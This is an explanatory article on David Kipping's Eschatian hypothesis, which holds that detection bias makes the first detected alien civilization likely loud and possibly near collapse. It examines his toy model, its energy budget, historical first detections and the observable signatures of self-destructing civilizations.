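# The Eschatian hypothesis: David Kipping's argument that the first aliens we detect will be loud and dying

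## What Kipping proposed and the detection bias behind it

The Eschatian hypothesis is a conjecture about the first alien civilization that astronomers will detect, if they ever detect one. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, proposed it in December 2025 in a short note, *The Eschatian Hypothesis*. He argues that the first confirmed detection is "most likely" to be an atypical civilization that produces an unusually strong signal and, more tentatively, that this civilization is "plausibly" in a transitory, unstable or even terminal phase. The first claim rests on how telescopes sample the sky, and the second on an idea about why civilizations become conspicuous. Kipping grants that the observational argument does not strictly require the second claim.

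*Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) defines technosignatures as "remotely detectable indicators of extraterrestrial technology". These include deliberate radio messages and unintentional signs, such as industrial gas in a planet's atmosphere. Kipping calls a civilization loud when its technosignature is unusually strong in whatever channel astronomers are observing. Quiet civilizations have technosignatures of ordinary strength. Detection bias is the tendency of a survey to over-represent whatever it detects most easily.

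Kipping posted the note to the preprint server arXiv on 10 December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. It appeared in Research Notes of the AAS (the American Astronomical Society), volume 9, number 12, item 334, according to the blog Centauri Dreams. The preprint record, which Cowing (2025) reprinted under the note's own title, also carries the comment "Accepted to RNAAS". Universe Today's *The First Alien Civilization We Encounter Will Be Extremely Loud* mistakenly gave the journal as the Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society.

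The name comes from the Greek *eschatos*, "last", also the root of eschatology. It emphasizes the more tentative claim, as does Kipping's video on his YouTube channel, Cool Worlds, *Our First Contact with Aliens Will Be Their Last Words*. Felton (2025), in an article also called *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, quotes the video's description of first contact with "a civilization in its death throes". Kipping also imagines a doomed species deciding to broadcast because it has nothing left to lose. According to Universe Today, he wonders whether the Wow! signal, a strong radio burst from 1977 that never repeated, was such a cry for help. The note's argument includes none of this speculation about last messages, and would work just as well for a civilization that had no idea anyone could see it.

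### Why bright things dominate a catalog

The underlying effect is called Malmquist bias, after the Swedish astronomer Gunnar Malmquist, who described it in the 1920s. It is clear among the stars nearest the Sun. Reylé, Jardine and colleagues (2021), in *The 10 parsec sample in the Gaia era*, compiled as complete a list as they could of everything within 10 parsecs, or about 33 light-years. M stars, nearly all of them small, dim red dwarfs, make up around 61% of the stars and brown dwarfs there. The list has 249 M stars, 18 stars of the Sun's type and 4 of the hot, white A type. The A stars include Sirius and Vega, but even the brightest red dwarf is too faint for the naked eye, so a census by eye would miss the most common kind of star.

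Apparent brightness falls with the square of distance, so a star 100 times as luminous as another is visible 10 times as far away, and therefore throughout 1,000 times the volume. Even if luminous stars are 100 times rarer than dim ones, they will outnumber the dim ones ten to one in a catalog of everything above a certain apparent brightness. Astronomers therefore prefer to count everything inside a fixed volume where they can, but nobody can do that for civilizations.

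### Kipping's cases

Kipping's historical argument starts with exoplanets, planets that orbit other stars. In 1992 Aleksander Wolszczan and Dale Frail announced the first secure detection of exoplanets, which orbited a pulsar, the spinning remnant of an exploded star. A pulsar's pulses are so regular that the slight tug of a planet measurably changes their timing. Most astronomers had expected planets like those of the Solar System, and some openly doubted the result. The planets were real but very unusual. Of the 6,052 confirmed exoplanets in NASA's archive on 3 December 2025, Kipping counts eight around pulsars.

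Something similar happened when astronomers began to find planets around normal stars, starting with 51 Pegasi b in 1995. They measured how much a star wobbles as its planet pulls on it, and a heavy planet on a tight orbit pulls hardest. Of the 22 exoplanets confirmed before 2000, seven were hot Jupiters, which Kipping defines as planets heavier than Saturn that orbit within a tenth of the Earth-Sun distance. That is about a third, but by his figures less than one percent of Sun-like stars have such a planet.

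One of the two papers Kipping cites for that last figure, *The Frequency of Hot Jupiters Orbiting Nearby Solar-Type Stars* (Wright, Marcy and colleagues, 2012), actually found a rate of 1.2%, give or take 0.38, using stellar wobble. Surveys that watch for a planet crossing the face of its star get lower rates, mostly between 0.3% and 0.6% according to *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars II* (2026), and the two methods seem to differ systematically. *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars* (Cui, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) put the rate at 0.39%, using NASA's TESS satellite and a sample of about two million stars.

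Kipping's comparison also mixes a share of planets with a share of stars. (Centauri Dreams confuses the two when it reports that hot Jupiters are under one percent of the exoplanets found so far.) The same TESS results allow a fairer comparison. Cui and colleagues find 9.4 planets per 100 stars, counting only planets with at least twice the Earth's radius and orbits of 16 days or less. Hot Jupiters are roughly 4% of that group and a smaller share of planets in general. The early catalogs therefore still overrepresented them, as Kipping argues, by a factor of eight or more.

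His other two cases concern stars. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are giants, swollen stars late in their lives, although fewer than one percent of all stars are giants. A galaxy the size of the Milky Way produces only about two supernovae a century, but astronomers find thousands every year because exploding stars are bright enough to see in a great many distant galaxies.

These cases support different parts of the hypothesis. The first planets detected around other stars, pulsar planets and hot Jupiters, were loud and rare, but they last, and nothing about 51 Pegasi b suggests that astronomers caught it in a brief phase. Giants and supernovae are brief and come near or at the end of a star's life, so they are the proper analogy for a civilization that flares up before it dies. But neither was a first detection, and people have seen giant stars for as long as they have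 looked at the sky. Giants and supernovae illustrate how loud, brief phases are over-represented in a large sample. So none of Kipping's examples is a first detection that was loud because the object was dying.

### More firsts, and a calculation for biosignatures

In May 2026 Ravi Kopparapu, of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, extended the argument from technology to life. *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common* (Kopparapu 2026) adds to the list of historical cases. Scorpius X-1, the first X-ray source found outside the Solar System, is the brightest in the sky after the Sun. The first quasar identified, 3C 273, is the brightest at visible wavelengths. Ceres, the first asteroid discovered, which Giuseppe Piazzi found in 1801, is the largest. The paper also lists the Lorimer burst, the first known fast radio burst. Such bursts are flashes of radio waves that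 last a few milliseconds.

The Lorimer burst is the most instructive of these because Macquart and Ekers (2017), in *FRB event rate counts I*, reconstructed how it was discovered. They compared 17 bursts from the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. The Lorimer burst had a fluence (the energy received over the whole flash) of more than 150 jansky-milliseconds, while the strongest of the other 16 had about 7. It was so strong that the telescope's software treated it as interference and deleted it from the beam where it was brightest. Duncan Lorimer's team found it only because it also appeared in the neighboring beams. If bursts are spread evenly through space, the chance that any single detection is this extreme is about 0.02%.

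Parkes had recorded two ordinary bursts earlier in 2001, each with a fluence just under 3. Astronomers found them in the archive years later, once they knew from the Lorimer burst what to look for. Kipping's prediction is likewise about the first *confirmed* detection, which can be highly unusual even if a telescope has already recorded weaker, typical signals that nobody noticed.

An atypical first detection can also mislead astronomers about how common such events are. Astronomers inferred from the Lorimer burst alone that about 400 events of that strength occurred across the whole sky each day, but wider searches later lowered the estimate to around 10, as *A Matched Survey for the Enigmatic Low Radio Frequency Transient ILT J225347+862146* (2021) recounts. Macquart and Ekers want to exclude the burst from population statistics entirely. It comes closer than any of Kipping's own cases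 to a first detection that was both loud and brief, although its brevity did not set it apart, since every fast radio burst is brief.

The James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) studies a planet's atmosphere using the starlight that filters through it as the planet passes in front of its star. A large planet with a light, puffy atmosphere leaves a much stronger imprint on that light than a small one with a heavy, compact atmosphere. Kopparapu's own calculation compares a planet like K2-18b, a "sub-Neptune" with 2.6 times the Earth's radius and a hydrogen-rich atmosphere, with an Earth analog around a similar star. The larger radius makes the sub-Neptune's signal 2.6 times stronger. Its molecules have an average weight of 2.3, against 28 in a mostly nitrogen atmosphere, which multiplies the signal by about another 12, for a total of about 32.

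In this kind of observation, the distance at which a planet can be detected grows in proportion to its signal, so the volume searched grows with the cube of the signal. With a signal 32 times stronger, inhabited sub-Neptunes could be about 30,000 times rarer than inhabited Earth analogs and still have an even chance of being found first. This estimate is uncertain. Kopparapu notes that K2-18b's stronger gravity compresses its atmosphere and lowers the ratio from 32 to 24. Kopparapu describes the two ratios as similar, but cubing widens the difference, and the break-even point falls to about 14,000. With either ratio, the first find could well be unrepresentative, even if inhabited Earth analogs were thousands of times more common.

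But the same paper describes a situation in which the bias nearly disappears. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory will photograph planets directly, using an instrument to block the star's glare. The instrument will also hide any planet that appears too close to its star, however strong the planet's signal is, and planets on similar orbits become hidden at similar distances from Earth. When this limit sets the telescope's range, loud and quiet planets can be seen equally far away, and the most common type of inhabited planet is likely to be found first. Kopparapu expects the real case to lie somewhere between the extremes, with strong signals keeping a modest advantage among the planets the telescope can see at all.

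The same condition applies to technosignatures, where loudness makes detection more likely only if the particular search can detect louder sources from farther away. If a survey examines a fixed list of nearby stars and is sensitive enough to detect even a quiet civilization around any of them, loudness makes no difference, and whichever kind of civilization is more common on the list will probably be found first.

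### Were the cases picked to fit?

Kipping and Kopparapu gave examples of extreme first detections but did not count how many of all first detections in astronomy were extreme. Examples are easy to find because almost any object is extreme in some respect. Ceres, the first asteroid discovered, is the largest, but Vesta is the brightest as seen from Earth, and astronomers did not find it until 1807, after three others. If loudness means the strength of the signal that reaches the telescope, Ceres is a counterexample. Kopparapu's list contains another entry that fits poorly. The first radio source detected beyond the Solar System was the Milky Way itself, not the brighter Cygnus A. Kopparapu attributes this to Karl Jansky's antenna, whose wide, blurry beam favored diffuse emission over compact sources.

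Some first discoveries were fairly typical of their class. The first white dwarf that astronomers recognized, 40 Eridani B, has about the average mass for a white dwarf, and it was found early because it is only 16 light-years away. The first pulsar, which Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed in 1967, turns once every 1.3 seconds, which is an ordinary rate. Astronomers did not find the extreme ones, which spin hundreds of times a second, until 1982. Whether a first discovery looks typical also depends on how the class is defined. Pluto is unusually large if it counts as the first object discovered beyond Neptune, but if the count starts with the modern searches, the first was 1992 QB1, which is so typical that astronomers named a class of ordinary orbits after it.

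"The first is usually an outlier" is a decent rule of thumb at best, and nobody has measured how often it fails. This weakens the appeal to history more than the hypothesis, because Malmquist bias follows from geometry and would hold even if Kipping had cited no cases. But geometry alone doesn't determine whether loudness outweighs rarity in a given population. Astronomers can work this out for giant stars because they know how rare and how luminous those stars are. They don't have either figure for civilizations, and Kipping himself says it "remains unproven" that loud ones would be easier to find than a more abundant quiet population.

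## The model: how loud and how brief

Kipping uses what he calls a "very simple toy model" to find out when loudness would outweigh rarity. A toy model leaves out most of the detail to isolate one effect, and Centauri Dreams describes this one as "theoretical and idealized, not predictive". The model compares the number of loud civilizations a survey could detect with the number of quiet ones. The total number of civilizations, which nobody knows, cancels out of the comparison.

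The flux that reaches a telescope from a source of luminosity L at distance d is L/(4πd²). If S is the faintest flux that the telescope can register, it can detect the source out to a distance of

√(L / 4πS),

the formula that Grimaldi and Marcy (2018), in *Bayesian approach to SETI*, use for radio signals. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) The volume within that distance grows as its cube, and therefore as L^(3/2), just as it does for stars.

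Kipping gives civilizations an average lifetime T and two possible luminosities in whatever channel astronomers are observing. A fraction f₊ of civilizations, the loud fraction, become loud at some point. These civilizations spend a share t₊ of their lives, the loud time, at the higher luminosity L₊. The rest of the time they have the lower luminosity L₋, as civilizations that never become loud always do. At any moment, the share of civilizations that are loud is f₊ times t₊, which Kipping calls the duty cycle, η₊. In the equations, the loud phase can come at any point in a civilization's life, not only at the end.

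Multiplying the number of civilizations in each state by the volume in which they are detectable gives the ratio of loud to quiet detections:

N₊/N₋ = [η₊ / (1 − η₊)] × (L₊/L₋)^(3/2)

If loud civilizations are rare, 1 − η₊ is close to 1, and the ratio simplifies to

N₊/N₋ ≈ η₊ (L₊/L₋)^(3/2).

Loud detections therefore outnumber quiet ones when L₊/L₋ is greater than η₊^(−2/3). With a duty cycle of one in a million, a loud civilization must be more than 10,000 times as bright as a quiet one. At exactly 10,000 times, it can be detected 100 times as far away, and so in a million times the volume, which just makes up for its rarity. The required brightness grows more slowly than the rarity, so if loud civilizations were 1,000 times rarer, they would need to be only 100 times brighter.

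Kipping's duty cycle of one in a million is an illustration, not an estimate. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) uses "duty cycle" differently, for the share of a civilization's lifespan in which it is technologically active at all, and reports values from 0.38 to 1.00. These come from simulations of ten possible futures for Earth's civilization over 1,000 years, with collapses and recoveries. Kipping assumes that quiet civilizations are always active. If they were active only 38% of the time, the brightness needed in his example would fall by about half.

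### An energy budget

So far, a loud phase could be as bright and as long as one likes. Kipping links the two by giving each civilization the same average amount of energy, E, to use over its lifetime. A quiet civilization then has a luminosity of about E/T. A loud one releases a share α of its energy, the energy share, during a loud phase that lasts t₊T, so its luminosity in that phase is αE/(t₊T). Dividing one by the other gives

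L₊/L₋ ≈ α/t₊,

and putting this into the ratio of detections gives

N₊/N₋ ≈ f₊ α^(3/2) t₊^(−1/2).

Loud civilizations dominate when α is greater than (t₊/f₊²)^(1/3).

In Kipping's example, every civilization goes loud (f₊ = 1) for about 4 days of its 10,000-year history (t₊ = one in a million). Each must then release at least 1% of its lifetime energy, a century's worth of normal output, in those 4 days.

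The note's abstract gives the 1% figure but omits the assumption that all civilizations go loud, which is the most favorable case. If only one in 100 does, by the same formula a loud civilization must use about 22% of its lifetime energy, or more than 2,000 years of normal output in 4 days. At one in 1,000 it must use all of its energy, and below that, loud civilizations cannot dominate. Kipping doesn't work through these cases or test the model's other assumptions, so the corrected figures for his example are extensions of his arithmetic, not results from the note.

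### Years of watching

Kipping's ratio counts the civilizations that are loud at one moment, whereas the supernova tallies that inspired it count explosions over years of observation. In *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024), Brian Lacki of the SETI program Breakthrough Listen derives the rule for a survey of limited length. A survey can detect any source that is on when the survey starts or switches on before it ends. The expected number of such sources is therefore the rate at which they appear, multiplied by the sum of a source's duration and the survey's length. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* uses the same sum for signals that have crossed the Earth since 1960.

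For a survey that watches the whole sky continuously for ten years, t₊ in the ratio of detections becomes t₊ + 10 years/T. In Kipping's example, this raises the effective loud time from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The brightness ratio that loud civilizations need falls from 10,000 to about 100, and the energy share falls from 1% to 0.01%, or one year of normal output. The gain is the same if fewer civilizations go loud:

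| Share of civilizations that go loud | Brightness ratio (energy share) needed in a snapshot | Needed in ten years of continuous watching |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 (1%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| 1 in 100 | 215,000 (22%) | 2,150 (0.2%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 (100%) | 10,000 (1%) |

This correction helps the hypothesis a great deal, and Kipping could have claimed it. But some of the gain disappears if astronomers also use the ten years to look for quiet sources. In the formula that Grimaldi and Marcy use for narrowband radio searches, the faintest detectable flux is inversely proportional to the square root of the observing time. Ten years is about 1,000 times as long as a 4-day burst, so if astronomers could combine all the data perfectly, they would detect steady sources about 32 times fainter than the faintest detectable burst. The brightness ratio needed when all civilizations go loud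 would then rise from 100 to about 3,200. Real surveys also have gaps, and one that returned to each part of the sky only once a month would miss most 4-day bursts.

### The shape of the Galaxy

The exponent of 3/2 follows from assuming that civilizations are spread evenly through three-dimensional space. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (2018) uses the same assumption to compare searches, but notes that there is no reason to expect an even spread. The Milky Way is a disk about 100 times as wide as it is thick, and *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) treats it as two-dimensional.

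Grimaldi and Marcy place their hypothetical transmitters in the Galaxy's thin disk, where the density of stars falls by nearly two-thirds with every 520 light-years above or below the midplane. The number of transmitters within range grows as the cube of the distance only out to about 1,000 light-years. Beyond that, more and more of the added volume lies in the nearly empty space above and below the disk, so the number grows roughly as the square of the distance, and therefore in proportion to luminosity. If telescopes could see both loud and quiet civilizations well beyond the thickness of the disk, a duty cycle of one in a million would require a brightness ratio of about a million, instead of 10,000.

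The size of the Galaxy limits how much extra brightness can increase loud detections. Grimaldi and Marcy estimate that only about one in 100,000 of the Galaxy's transmitters would lie within 500 light-years of Earth. If telescopes could detect quiet civilizations out to that distance, loud ones in the Galaxy, however bright, would come from a population only 100,000 times larger. With a duty cycle of one in a million, quiet detections would then outnumber loud ones in a snapshot by about ten to one.

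How much this matters depends on how faint quiet civilizations are. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* calculates that a Breakthrough Listen search could detect a transmitter radiating one megawatt equally in all directions only within 2.7 parsecs, or about 9 light-years. The same search could detect a transmitter 10,000 times as powerful out to about 880 light-years, which is just inside the region where the cube rule holds. Kipping's example therefore works if quiet civilizations are as faint as the one-megawatt transmitter, but not if they are detectable across hundreds of light-years. Better telescopes will move the Galaxy's civilizations closer to the second case by making them detectable from farther away.

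Supernovae avoid the problem because astronomers can see them in other galaxies, which fill space fairly evenly on the largest scales. A civilization would find it hard to become that bright. If a telescope could barely detect its quiet phase from 100 light-years away, it would have to become about 600 million times brighter for the same telescope to detect it from the distance of Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Astronomers have already set limits on far brighter sources. In *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, a later paper in his series, Lacki (2025) concludes that fewer than about one in a million large galaxies have civilizations that together broadcast in radio at "Kardashev Type III" levels, meaning with power comparable to the output of a whole galaxy.

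### Short bursts and single channels

In Kipping's formula, at a fixed energy share, the expected number of detections rises without limit as bursts get shorter. If a civilization releases the same energy in a hundredth of the time, its burst is 100 times as bright and detectable in 1,000 times the volume. The burst is only a hundredth as likely to be happening at any given moment, so the expected number of detections in a snapshot rises tenfold. In a long survey it rises nearly 1,000-fold, because the number of bursts that occur during the survey hardly depends on how long each one lasts.

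Detectors end this because a camera adds up the light that arrives during an exposure, which makes a flash shorter than the exposure look fainter than it was. *A high-rate foreground of sub-second flares from geosynchronous satellites* (2020) notes that the 30-second exposures of the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California, could dilute a satellite's brief glint of sunlight by a factor of more than 100. Shorter exposures reduce the loss. *Second-timescale Glints from Satellites and Space Debris Detected with Tomo-e Gozen* (2025) converts flashes to a common half-second exposure, in which a flash lasting a tenth of a second appears a fifth as bright.

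For bursts shorter than the exposure, only the total energy matters, and the exposure time replaces the burst's duration in Kipping's formula. With 30-second exposures and a lifetime of 10,000 years, even an instantaneous burst would need about 0.05% of a civilization's lifetime energy, or four and a half years of normal output, for loud detections to match quiet ones in a snapshot. This assumes that every civilization produces such a burst. In practice, modern sky surveys have largely missed events shorter than a minute, according to *Orbital Foregrounds for Ultra-Short Duration Transients* (2020), because astronomers typically design these surveys for supernova-like changes over days to months.

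The energy budget has a different problem. Its L is a civilization's total energy divided by time, but L in the ratio of detections is the power radiated in one detection channel, such as a band of radio frequencies. The two definitions give the same brightness ratio only if the civilization puts the same share of its energy into that channel when it is loud as when it is quiet.

Earth's history shows how far channel power and total energy use can diverge. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett 2026) describes how a few powerful, narrowband analog transmitters dominated Earth's radio output from about 1930 to 1990. Since then, large numbers of weak, broadband digital devices have replaced them as the main source. Most radio searches look for narrowband signals, so Earth became harder for them to detect even as its energy use kept rising. Waste heat tracks total energy use much more closely, because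 the energy a civilization uses eventually becomes heat. Garrett therefore recommends searching for waste heat, whatever technology a civilization might have.

Kipping's formula is easy to correct for a change in the share of energy that goes into the observed channel. If that share is c times as large during the loud phase, the fraction of its energy that a civilization needs to use falls by a factor of c. With c = 1,000, his 1% becomes 0.001%, or about five weeks of normal output. But a violent outburst that releases most of its energy in another channel may not be loud.

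Aiming a signal further reduces the power needed to be loud. The radar at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico had a transmitter of about one megawatt. To anyone in its beam, it looked as bright as a transmitter sending 20 trillion watts in all directions, which is roughly the power that all of humanity uses. Few observers would be in the beam, but the longer range more than makes up for that. Concentrating power by a factor of G limits the beam to 1/G of the sky but multiplies the volume of space within range by G^(3/2), so the expected number of detections grows by √G. For Arecibo's radar, that means about 4,500 times as many detections as the same transmitter would get without a dish. A civilization could therefore become loud by redirecting power it already uses, with no crisis and hardly any strain on its energy supply.

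### Even odds, and possibly no detections

At Kipping's threshold, loud and quiet detections are equally common, so the first detection has a 50% chance of being loud, too low to support his "most likely" claim. A 90% chance requires nine loud detections for every quiet one, and loud civilizations must be about 4.3 times as bright as the threshold to produce that ratio. This raises the brightness ratio in his snapshot example to 43,000 and the energy share to 4.3%. If only one civilization in 100 goes loud, the required energy share rises to 93%.

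Real civilizations would presumably have a range of luminosities, not just two. Suppose the number of civilizations at each luminosity L falls off as a power law, L^(−γ). The brightest ones then dominate detections if γ is less than 5/2 in evenly filled space, or less than 2 in a flat disk. This generalizes Kipping's condition, but nobody knows γ, or even whether a power law is the right form. Lacki warns that when such a distribution is shallow, sources too rare for any practical survey to catch can dominate the average luminosity.

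The same problem affects Kipping's ratio, which would be just as high if no loud civilizations were close enough to detect. Lacki's "discreteness criterion" is that astronomers should expect a detection only if their survey will sample an average of about one source or more. Suppose that the Galaxy has 1,000 civilizations at any time, and that each lasts 10,000 years and goes loud once, for 4 days. The chance that any of them is loud at a given moment is about one in 1,000. One goes loud every ten years on average, so a ten-year survey able to detect these bursts throughout the Galaxy would expect to find about one. A survey that reached only 1% of the civilizations would need about 1,000 years to expect one.

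Past searches offer a rough check on these numbers. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* cites earlier work by Claudio Grimaldi, which found that if no artificial signal has reached Earth since 1960, the whole Galaxy produces fewer than one to five per century. Even at the top of that range, a perfect ten-year survey would have only about a 40% chance of catching a new signal. But a 4-day burst could easily have reached Earth without any telescope recording it, so six decades without a confirmed detection are only weak evidence against civilizations that are loud so briefly.

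## Would a dying civilization be loud, and what would finding one tell us?

Kipping's equations do not involve a civilization's death, and he concedes in his note that instability is "not strictly required" for the detection bias. He still considers the idea "well-motivated".

### Why Kipping expects instability

Kipping argues partly by analogy with stars. A star spends most of its life in balance, with its internal pressure holding up its weight. Giants and supernovae appear when that balance changes abruptly, and neither state can last. Kipping suggests that the most conspicuous civilizations will also be out of balance. His example is a global nuclear war, which he calls the brightest luminosity a civilization like ours could achieve. But a dying star is bright because its mass holds an enormous reserve of energy. A civilization would have to build such a reserve, so the analogy holds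 only if a collapse would release enough energy.

Kipping also cites the Sustainability Solution, a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox. The paradox is that the Galaxy is old enough for a civilization to have colonized it several times over, yet we see no sign that any has. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox assumes exponential growth, which human populations have rarely if ever sustained. A civilization that grows exponentially must eventually slow down or collapse, and either outcome could leave the Galaxy looking empty. It might even colonize the whole Galaxy and then collapse so quickly, by astronomical standards, that we would be unlikely to detect it.

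Kipping also draws on the economist Robin Hanson's idea of the Great Filter. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star system, through simple cells, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals, to a civilization that spreads across the universe. None of a billion trillion stars seems to have produced such a civilization in time for us to see it. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and the Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes the whole path so hard. If much of the filter lies ahead of us, nearly every civilization at our stage fails to expand, perhaps because it destroys itself. Hanson suspects that most of it lies in the biological steps behind us.

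In his video, in a passage Felton quotes, Kipping cites the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder: "Any sufficiently advanced civilization is indistinguishable from nature." On this view, mature civilizations live so sustainably that they leave no signs for astronomers to notice.

These ideas suggest that fast-growing civilizations don't last and that lasting ones are hard to see, but not that a civilization gets brighter as it fails. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) draws almost the opposite lesson from the Sustainability Solution: intelligent life may destroy itself before its activity becomes observable, or be too busy saving its planet to make spectacular gestures. In their simulations of Earth's future, Blanco and colleagues treat a collapsed civilization as switched off and undetectable.

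A civilization's conspicuous phase can also be brief without any collapse. In Garrett's model, a civilization is detectable only while its technology is between a lower and an upper level, so it drops out of view once it passes the upper level, even though it is still thriving. Faster growth shortens the detectable phase. If artificial intelligence makes technology double every five years, the phase lasts about a century. At the faster rates Garrett considers for "post-biological" civilizations, it lasts less than 20 years.

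### What self-destruction would look like

Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015), in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations*, used Earth as a test case to work out what a distant astronomer might see if humanity wiped itself out. They considered only disasters that are self-inflicted, technologically plausible and complete, because an asteroid impact or an ecological collapse could happen on a planet with no intelligent life. Their estimates of how long the evidence would last range from a few years to more than 100,000:

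| Cause | What astronomers might see | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Gamma-ray flash, glowing air, loss of ozone | Up to 5 years |
| Engineered disease | Gases from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
| Self-copying machines that consume living matter ("grey goo") | Dust and deserts of artificial grains | More than 1,000 years |
| Air pollution | Industrial gases in the planet's spectrum | 10 to 100,000 years |
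| Colliding satellites | A ring of debris around the planet | Up to 100,000 years |
| Nuclear waste dumped into the star | Unusual elements in the star's spectrum | More than 100,000 years |
| Destruction of the whole planet | A flash lasting days, then a disk of debris | Up to 100,000 years |

The violent events tend to leave the shortest-lived evidence. In a nuclear war, each bomb's gamma rays would last only milliseconds. Radioactive fallout would then make the air glow green, perhaps ten times as brightly as usual, for several years. But the explosions would also fill the atmosphere with dust and soot, which would partly hide the other signs and could also come from an asteroid impact. Stevens and colleagues conclude that astronomers would need to observe several independent signs in short succession to be sure of a nuclear war, which is a serious obstacle for a hypothesis about the first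 *confirmed* detection.

The longer-lived signs often don't show whether anyone is still alive. A star polluted with nuclear waste could belong to a living civilization or a dead one. Some chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases that damaged Earth's ozone layer, break down much faster than others. If astronomers found only the long-lived kinds, the civilization might have died, or it might have stopped making CFCs, as ours largely has.

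### The energy of a nuclear war

Stevens and colleagues put the world's nuclear arsenal at about 6 million kilotons of TNT, or 2.5 × 10¹⁹ joules (misprinted once in the paper as 2.5 × 10¹⁶). They compare the combined explosion with a gamma-ray burst, a flash from a collapsing star or a stellar merger that can release around 10⁴⁴ joules. If all the weapons went off together, an observer 8 astronomical units away, closer than Saturn is to the Sun, would receive about as much energy as Earth received from a relatively nearby burst in 1998. The nearest star is more than 30,000 times farther away, so by the inverse-square law, matching the burst from there would take about a billion times more energy. They say a war would need to release that much to be detectable from outside the Solar System.

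Matching a particular gamma-ray burst is a stricter test than being barely detectable, and estimates for visible light are more hopeful. In *At What Distance Can We Detect a Nuclear Explosion in the Universe?* (2025), Jeff Mangum of the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory estimates that JWST could see a one-megaton bomb explode from at most about 6 light-years away. On the same assumptions, it could see the whole arsenal exploding in the same second from about 460 light-years. Mangum calls these assumptions very optimistic, since they include a telescope watching at exactly the right moment. The calculation also ignores the glare of the planet's star. A star like the Sun would be more than a billion times brighter than even the combined flash.

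A single small bomb would also be easy to mistake for something natural. In The Debrief's *Let It Be… An Intelligent Signal*, the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb compares its light to that of a meter-sized interstellar meteor, which he says strikes Earth about once a decade. He thinks several faint flashes over days or months could reveal a war, but that even our most aggressive nuclear conflict would be "barely noticeable from interstellar space".

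Kipping's energy budget leads to a similar answer. At 20 trillion watts, humanity would use about 6 × 10²⁴ joules over 10,000 years. The arsenal, his own illustration of a loud ending, holds about four millionths of that, or two weeks of normal energy use. His example of a 4-day loud phase requires at least 1%, which is about 2,500 times more.

Ten years of continuous watching would lower the requirement to 0.01%, which is still 25 times more than the arsenal contains. A much shorter war could pass this easier test. If all the weapons exploded within about three and a half hours, the planet's average power output during the war would be 100 times normal, which is just enough if every civilization fights such a war. But that would only bring the odds to even, and at 100 times humanity's present power, astronomers might well find neither kind of civilization.

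### Endings that could be loud enough

A much more powerful civilization could destroy itself more visibly. Stevens and colleagues calculate that breaking up an Earth-sized planet takes about 10³² joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in several days. Astronomers might notice that, but they would first have to rule out a collision between two planets. A civilization able to do it would probably be conspicuous already, though. If it normally used the whole output of a Sun-like star, breaking up a planet would take only about a millionth of the energy it used in 10,000 years. That is an even smaller share than a nuclear war would take of our own 10,000-year energy budget.

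Slow damage needs less brightness because it lasts longer. Kipping mentions climate change, CFCs and air pollution as unsustainable practices that astronomers have already proposed as technosignatures. If every civilization spent a tenth of its life in a heavily polluted phase, a signal only about four times as strong in that phase as at other times would be enough for loud detections to match quiet ones. But these signs are faint. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) asked how far away present-day instruments, including some still in development, could detect present-day Earth. They found that planetary radar of the kind Arecibo had would be detectable from 12,000 light-years away, but the best sign outside the radio band from only about 12. Stevens and colleagues cite an estimate that JWST could detect CFCs in the air of an Earth-like planet at ten times Earth's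 level.

Exponential growth offers a better argument for a loud ending, though Kipping doesn't make it. Suppose a civilization's energy use grows 2% a year, doubling every 35 years, until its resources run out and it collapses. It then uses half of its lifetime energy in its last 35 years, when it is on average about 140 times as bright as a civilization that spreads the same energy evenly over 10,000 years. Kipping's formula requires a brightness ratio of only about 43 if every civilization ends this way, and 140 is enough if about one in six does. The argument works only for signals that track total energy use, such as waste heat, and the loud phase lasts decades instead of days. It also depends on Kipping's assumption that all civilizations use the same total energy over their lifetimes. Without that assumption, a civilization that leveled off at its peak would be just as bright and would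 stay that way.

A doomed civilization could most easily be loud by sending a message, as Kipping imagines in his video. A species that had kept quiet for fear of hostile neighbors would have no reason to stay silent once it faced destruction from within. Haqq-Misra and Baum had already described "graveyard broadcasts", which might come from the survivors of a collapse or from an automatic transmitter built beforehand.

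Such a message would take very little energy. Running a one-megawatt transmitter like Arecibo's for a year uses about a millionth of the energy in the world's nuclear arsenal, and the beam would be detectable thousands of light-years away. But it would cover only a tiny part of the sky. A civilization that spent an hour on each star could reach about 8,800 stars in a year, and anyone there would have to be listening during the hour the signal arrived. The senders would also need a working power supply and enough warning to plan the broadcast. A sudden war might leave them neither, and Haqq-Misra and Baum expect that a collapse would more readily destroy the ability to broadcast than change a planet's atmosphere.

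Two Cold War proposals would have used nuclear weapons to signal other civilizations. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, recounts how the astronomer James Elliot suggested in 1971 that the United States and the Soviet Union explode their combined arsenals far from Earth, so that other civilizations might detect the X-rays. Kipping mentions Elliot's plan in a footnote. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed a series of nuclear explosions around the Solar System that would flash a simple code.

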